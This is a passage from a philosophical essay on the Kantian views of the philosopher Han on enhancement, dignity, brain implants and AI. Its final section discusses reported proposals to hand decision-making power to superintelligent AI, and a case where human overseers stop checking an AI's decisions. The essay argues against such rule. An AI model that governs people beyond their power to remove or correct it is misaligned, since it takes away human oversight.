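Han then argues that free will loses its present basis, because people have so far ascribed it to a natural individual with a single identity. He asks in what sense an altered person's will would still be free, and whether her actions would belong to her or to the alterations. If a company gives a man a false memory of an insult and he hits the supposed offender, it is reasonable to blame the company for much of the assault. But the man could have remembered the insult without hitting anyone, since people with ordinary false memories still make choices. The example casts more doubt on the practice of holding people responsible over time than on the freedom of every individual decision, though Han is right that law, morality and everyday agreements all rely on that practice.

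For a Kantian, the woman and the three people with her memories remain four persons. Each can act on moral principles, so each is an end in herself, and nobody may dispose of one because copies of her memories remain. Doing so would treat her as replaceable by an equivalent, which is what Kant means by having a price. Exchangeable memories are a bigger problem for accountability. When Kant condemns a false promise to repay money, he assumes that the person who promises on Monday is the one who owes the money on Friday. If memories could be exchanged, people would need another way to decide who is bound by a promise.

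The example also supports Habermas more than Han seems to notice. Habermas says that a person can see herself as the author of her actions only if she assumes a continuous self through her life. Someone who could rewrite her memories would interfere with that assumption far more directly than parents who edited her genes, since she would still have her own memories after the gene editing, including her reasons for resenting it.

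### Work, inequality and outside control

Han is optimistic about human self-improvement but acknowledges its dangers. He expects AI to take over more jobs, including those that used to require advanced education, while new jobs demand even more knowledge and skill. He says nobody knows what will become of people who can't meet those demands. Gene technology and implants are expensive, so they could make the strong stronger and the weak weaker. A brain interface could also contain a back door or a harmful program that lets someone else control the user's brain.

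Ye (2023) argues that AI can harm human agency and freedom as much without a brain implant, in response to the philosopher Zhai Zhenming's warning about invasive brain–computer interfaces. Ye also worries that people will lose jobs that give meaning to their lives. Han's remedy for lost work is continued learning, by individuals and by humanity as a whole, and using technology to relieve people of repetitive labour. This may help people who can retrain, but it does less for those who enjoyed the work they lost, such as a translator who liked translating.

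Han proposes to address inequality through wide access to the technology and new principles of justice, though he doesn't say what the principles would be. He argues that even the most primitive tools made people unequal, and that people have never stopped inventing because of this. He thinks the aim should be to let everyone use equally efficient equipment. Gan Shaoping (2025), in *自然性与自主性* ("Naturalness and Autonomy"), also thinks that autonomy supports changing the human genetic basis, but limits the changes by a principle of non-harm as well as by justice. Han needs something like the non-harm principle too. Equal access would not remove a back door from a brain implant, and many more people would have the implant. Equal access would not satisfy Habermas either, because parents would still be designing their children even if the technology were free.

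Han responds to the fear that machines will leave people behind by arguing that people must improve too. He thinks they already do, since every advance in AI so far has come from human creativity, and AI would stay at its present level if humans stopped developing. But tools can improve without their users improving. A better calculator doesn't make its user better at mental arithmetic, and the link between better tools and better users weakens further once machines help improve machines. This is presumably why Han also wants people to use gene technology and implants on themselves, and says that only such technology can make up for where human abilities lag behind AI. If most people took his advice, those who preferred to stay as they were would find it increasingly hard to get a job.

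## 2025: The human being as an end and the limits on technology

In 2019, Han mostly argued against people who wanted to stop human beings from changing. In the 2025 interview, he talks more about what people must not do with technology. Zovko raises the subject by asking about a remark in Kant's essay on enlightenment. As Zovko presents it, Kant was criticising the French materialist La Mettrie when he said that man is "far more than a machine" because of his freedom. Zovko adds that people must be considered according to their dignity, which rests on autonomy, and asks whether Han finds this warning important today.

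In *What is Enlightenment?*, Kant makes a narrower point. The phrase comes from the essay's last sentence, which is about governments. Kant thinks that people who are free to argue in public gradually become better at handling freedom, and that this eventually changes how their rulers behave. A government then finds it to its own advantage to treat people, "who are now more than machines", in accordance with their dignity. Kant may be alluding to La Mettrie's *Man a Machine*, but he never names him. He also doesn't mention autonomy, which Zovko presumably took from the *Groundwork*, published a year later.

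Kant probably uses the word "now" to describe what people have learned to do, since elsewhere he ties dignity to a capacity they have all along. The word is still a little surprising, because it sounds as if people became more than machines by practising freedom. That reading would suit Han's earlier view that dignity develops, but Han doesn't discuss the wording.

He also doesn't discuss whether a machine could ever be more than a machine. Kant's contrast doesn't settle this, because it concerns people and doesn't show that everything they build must lack reason. Han says that for Kant the human being is an end, and that this partly answers Kant's question about what the human being is. When he mentions AI later in the same answer, he treats it only as a technology that people develop and use. Li Ling, Bai Shuoyang and Xiong Siqi (2025) go further in *生成式人工智能主体资质的本体论辨析* ("Ontology Analysis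 on the Subject Qualification of Generative Artificial Intelligence"). They deny on humanist grounds that generative AI can be a subject or have personal dignity, while Han denies neither possibility in 2019 or 2025.

### Whom to respect, and why

Han says that the human being, as an end, is a unity of mind and body, so morality protects the whole person. He points out that modern political philosophy counts life and bodily integrity among the basic rights. He also attributes to Kant a categorical imperative to preserve human life without exception. This reading is too strong, since Kant defended the death penalty for murder.

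But Han insists that the command to respect this whole person can come only from reason. Suppose a nurse has to turn a paralysed patient every few hours to prevent bedsores. She is looking after his body, and she may do it out of sympathy. If she comes to dislike him and loses that sympathy, she still has a duty to turn him. Han argues that morality makes a universal demand, which instincts and inclinations cannot supply.

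Under this distinction, a company that sells a woman a faulty phone has damaged something she owns, but one that sells her a faulty brain implant has injured her. Han can say this without claiming that dignity resides in her brain tissue, and so without opposing every implant.

### Research and its uses

Zovko's last question is about a conference in Hangzhou that October on responsibility in science and technology, in which Han was due to take part. PhilEvents' *AIPS 2025* (2025) gives AI a prominent place in the conference theme. It lists speakers only by affiliation, including Peking University, so it doesn't show whether Han spoke. The programme for the AI & Humanity Lab's *Workshop on Philosophy and AI* (2025), held at his university in April, also lists Han as giving a closing speech.

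Han tells Zovko that a Kantian view of this responsibility has at least three elements. First, the human being is an end, so technology must serve human existence and development and "never subordinate the human to technological means". Second, people create technology by using their reason, so suppressing technological development would amount to suppressing reason. Third, nobody has final knowledge of the world or of humanity's fate, so the present generation must govern the use of technology by a highest principle, which is to safeguard human dignity and safety.

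So Han would restrict the uses of technology but not research, and would apply stricter scrutiny to uses on human beings. His example is nuclear science, which produced atomic weapons but also energy and medical treatments. He thinks gene technology is different in kind, because its misuse could do catastrophic and irreparable harm to human life itself.

The distinction between research and use works well for nuclear physics, where a government can allow reactors and forbid bombs, but less well when the research itself is dangerous. A virus that scientists have made more infectious can escape from the laboratory before anyone decides how to use it. He Jiankui's experiment on embryos was both research and use, because it led to the birth of children. Han could classify such cases as uses and restrict them, but that would restrict a lot of research.

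He also conflates the claim that people *can't* stop research with the claim that they *shouldn't*. Curiosity may be part of human nature, but so is anger, and people limit how they act on anger. Reason can also give a scientist grounds not to run an experiment. Banning one line of research for a good reason is hardly an attack on reason itself, though Han would be right to object to a government that banned whole sciences because it found them uncomfortable.

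The two halves of his highest principle, dignity and safety, can also conflict. A care home could keep a confused but mobile old man safe by locking him in his room. In his answer to the question about Kant's remark, Han calls dignity the fundamental premise and adds safety as a further criterion, which suggests that dignity comes first. In his last answer, he lists the two without ranking them.

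### A test for gene technology

Han gives a more detailed standard for gene technology, at two levels. The first is permanent and forbids anything that endangers the fundamental interests of humanity, including the integrity of mind and body, aesthetic sensibility and the continuity of generations. The second changes with history. In every era, gene technology must meet the highest standards of safety, by which Han means it must not undermine that era's prevailing idea of mental and physical health, its aesthetic ideals of the body or its historical understanding of itself.

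An edit that prevented a fatal childhood disease would presumably pass both levels if it were safe. An edit that made people stronger but sterile would fail the first, at least if it were widespread. Han also acknowledges that people have changed their ideas of the body without altering genes, citing extensive tattooing and gender transition. He concludes that some genetic applications affect only the form of human life and not its essence. He considers germline editing more serious because it involves the relation between the individual and the species, but he does not say when, if ever, it is permissible.

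The second level is hard to reconcile with Han's own story about the early humans who refused to cook. They feared for their bodies and culture, and by the 2025 standard those fears would have given them a decent case. Han can reply that the standard is historical and changes as people's ideas change. But somebody has to go against the prevailing idea before it can change. If the test rules out every change that undermines the current idea, it favours small steps over large ones, whatever the merits of the large ones.

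A prevailing ideal can also be a bad one. In a society that prized pale skin, parents might edit their children to be paler, and this would support the aesthetic ideal of the time. A Kantian could object to this, as to the parents who wanted a violinist to show off, but the first level doesn't obviously rule it out, since the child could be healthy. Han needs to correct his second level with the principle that every person is an end, and he doesn't explain how the two fit together.

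### Justice before morality

Han thinks duties that everyone must observe belong mainly to justice, and specifically to basic rights, because people will follow a universal norm only if there is external coercion, and nobody can be coerced into being moral. He points out that diligence and frugality, once moral norms, have become matters of personal choice. For technology, this means a state should forbid back doors in brain implants by law and inspect the devices, rather than rely on the conscience of the company that makes them.

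He nevertheless expects states to realise these principles gradually, beginning with the most basic rights. States differ in wealth, history and belief, and introducing principles without the conditions to support them may even cause social instability. He therefore expects fairly high agreement within a country, where legal and economic institutions can protect rights, and only minimal agreement between countries. He thinks it evident, for example, that the citizens of one country can't be expected to guarantee even minimal medical care to those of another.

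This is sensible for expensive rights, since a poor country can't give everyone gene therapy next year. But it costs a government very little to refrain from reading its citizens' thoughts through their implants, so poverty is no excuse for delaying that protection. A minimal international agreement is also weakest where Han sees the greatest danger, because a child whose parents had her genes edited in a permissive country could grow up, move abroad and pass the edit on. Han also asks for timely norms and preventive mechanisms because technology is accelerating, which is hard to reconcile with waiting for conditions to mature.

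### Anthropocentrism and individuality

Han bases these limits on a position he calls anthropocentrism, which he says he has always held. Its ultimate aim is justice within this world, and he says it must exclude any form of "artificial intelligence-centrism". He doesn't define the second term, which could mean organising society around what AI systems need, trusting their judgment over people's, or giving them any moral standing of their own. Someone can reject the first two and still accept the third, just as a parent can refuse to let a household revolve around one child and still believe that the child matters.

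Han argues to Zovko that if Earth is the only oasis of life in the universe, anthropocentrism is all the more certain. This doesn't follow. If life is that rare, there is more reason to protect all of it, including nonhuman life.

His main reason is that every human being has a unique individuality, which he calls the fundamental difference between people and AI. Individuals form distinctive groups, and a civilised society is one in which these groups live together in peace, in keeping with the Chinese ideal of harmony without uniformity (和而不同). He adds that people need to appreciate and respect one another because they differ, and that if the differences vanished, there would be nothing to appreciate or respect.

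The contrast has some merit. An engineer can copy a program exactly and run it on a thousand computers, so that if one copy fails another can take over its work, but nobody can do this with a person. The contrast also recalls Kant's idea that whatever has a price can be replaced by an equivalent.

But uniqueness is too common to explain dignity. Even a potato has a unique shape. A Vermeer painting is irreplaceable in a more significant way, yet Kant still wouldn't call it an end in itself. Two copies of an AI system could also become different if they kept separate memories of working with different people for years, but it would be odd if that alone gave them dignity. Han presumably means a richer individuality of character and inner life. If so, he has to explain what a machine lacks, which brings back the questions about feeling and consciousness that he left open in 2019.

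People are a harder test for Han's argument than machines. In 2019 he said that people who shared one set of memories would no longer have unique personalities. If individuality gave people their standing, sharing memories could take that standing away. On Kant's account it couldn't, because respect depends on what people have in common, so two people who were alike in every detail would each be owed full respect. Han comes close to this view when he says that people may decline to admire someone but still owe them a baseline of respect within the law, since differences between people explain admiration much better than they explain that baseline.

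The claim about mind and body explains well why hunger, torture and careless surgery offend against dignity. It doesn't rule out dignity for machines, even though a program has no living body, because it describes the human beings to whom respect is due. Han doesn't argue that every being with dignity must be built this way. Kant's holy beings have reason without a human body. A robot has a body of sorts, so the argument would again depend on whether it had a mind. For weak AI, Han doesn't need to appeal to uniqueness or the human body. It is enough that people are ends and that nobody has shown these systems to be capable of morality. If an artificial agent were capable of it, neither reason would justify treating it as a mere tool.

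### What changed after 2019

The biggest change from Han's 2019 article is in what he concludes from uncertainty. In 2019 he draws an optimistic conclusion, arguing that nobody knows how far human beings can evolve, so it is arrogant to pass a final judgment now. He even warns that if human nature can't change, humanity is heading for obsolescence and extinction. In 2025 he argues that the same ignorance makes people responsible for limiting the misuse of technology, and he worries that biotechnology might contaminate the structure of human life.

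In 2019 Han treated dignity mainly as his opponents' best argument and told them they understood it too rigidly, but in 2025 it is half of his own highest principle. He also sounds less open to other kinds of minds. In 2019 he wanted the universality of reason to be compatible with several kinds of intelligence, and thought competition with artificial agents would drive human evolution forward. He mentions neither idea in 2025.

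The contrast with 2019 is easy to overstate, because Zovko asked about dangers and dignity, and a philosopher answering those questions will naturally sound more cautious than one attacking pessimists. In 2019 Han already wanted humanism to secure the high standing of human beings, and he called people's control over the direction of AI their firmest foothold. He also wanted new principles of justice then, and in both years he rejects stopping science. The two positions are compatible if he thinks people should change themselves, but only within limits that protect them. He hasn't gone back to the developing dignity of 2019 to say whether it is the same dignity he now wants to safeguard.

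### Is dignity too vague?

This matters because some philosophers doubt that the word "dignity" is much use. Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025), in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, note that the European Union's AI Act mentions dignity six times without defining it. They distinguish a status that depends on rank, manners or merit from the intrinsic worth of every human being. People can lose that status, but their intrinsic worth is supposed to be inviolable, so it is unclear how AI could threaten it.

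Rueda and colleagues themselves reply that a person can keep her dignity while others treat her as if she had none. Han can adopt this reply, and "safeguarding" dignity would then mean preventing such treatment. The reply is harder for him to adopt if dignity really develops, because it could then presumably diminish too.

Their other, more damaging complaint is that dignity often works as a slogan or stands in for a more concrete reason, such as equality, autonomy or the avoidance of harm. As a result, people have used it to argue both for and against care robots. A robot might let an old woman wash without a stranger's help, but it might also leave her without human company all week. Her family can't use Han's principle to decide whether to buy one.

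Rueda and colleagues recommend using the most concrete argument available, which is good advice for most of Han's cases. The concrete objection to a back door in a brain implant is that someone else could control the user. Dignity adds something to this objection, because if harm were the only issue, the maker could argue that the device helps its users more than the back door harms them. A Kantian would reply that control over a person shouldn't be traded for other benefits. The word "dignity" is worth keeping for this purpose, as long as whoever uses it also says what the wrong is.

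In *AI and the Crisis of the Self*, a chapter written during the Covid-19 pandemic, the legal scholar Ozlem Ulgen divides Kantian dignity into the status of people as reasoning agents and the treatment that respects this status. Her questions about status are quite practical: whether users of an AI system can act for reasons, whether they can identify the motives that prompt them to act and change those they don't recognise as their own, and whether they can opt out. Respectful treatment requires designers to protect people's rights, keep AI out of work it is unsuited to and put human needs first.

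For example, Facebook altered the emotional content of users' news feeds as part of a psychology study. Han's principle would let a critic say that this violated dignity, but Ulgen's questions let the critic explain why. Users couldn't identify what was influencing their mood, so they couldn't resist it or decline to take part.

Some of her argument is dated. She holds that algorithms can't exercise reflective judgment, and her example is a system that rejects an application for a health test because some information is missing. A current AI system could ask for the information or work out that it didn't matter. But her questions still apply to more capable systems. An applicant may want to contest the decision before a human being, and a system that gave the applicant no way to do so would fail her test, however capable it was.

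### Handing decisions to superintelligent AI

Han gave the interview before the dispute among AI leaders broke out in November 2026, so applying his standard to it goes beyond what he says there. Axios reported in "Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will" (November 2026) that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for keeping humans in charge. Anthropic said it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

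Newsweek (November 2026) reported in "Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI" that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He said that AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Han could accept Amodei's distinction. A passenger in a self-driving car chooses where to go and can tell it to stop, so the car serves her. An AI that governed people who had no way to remove it would subordinate them to a technology, however well it treated them. Kant's argument in the enlightenment essay also counts against such rule. He argues that one age can't bind the next to a creed it isn't allowed to correct, and that such a contract is void even if parliaments confirm it. By the same reasoning, a majority vote to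 give an AI power permanently wouldn't be legitimate, because it would also bind people who aren't born yet.

Cases are harder when people keep the power to overrule a machine but stop using it. Suppose a health ministry lets an AI allocate donor organs, and the minister may reverse any decision. After ten good years she has never done so, and the ministry no longer employs anyone who could tell a bad decision from a good one. The ministry is much like the people Kant mocks for letting a book understand for them and a physician choose their diet. But if the AI saves several hundred patients a year who would have died under the old committee, safety is a strong reason to leave it alone. The ministry could pay experts to keep checking the decisions, so that it could take over again if necessary. It would still have to decide how many deaths to accept when the experts and the AI disagreed, and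 Han's principle of dignity and safety provides no way to decide that.
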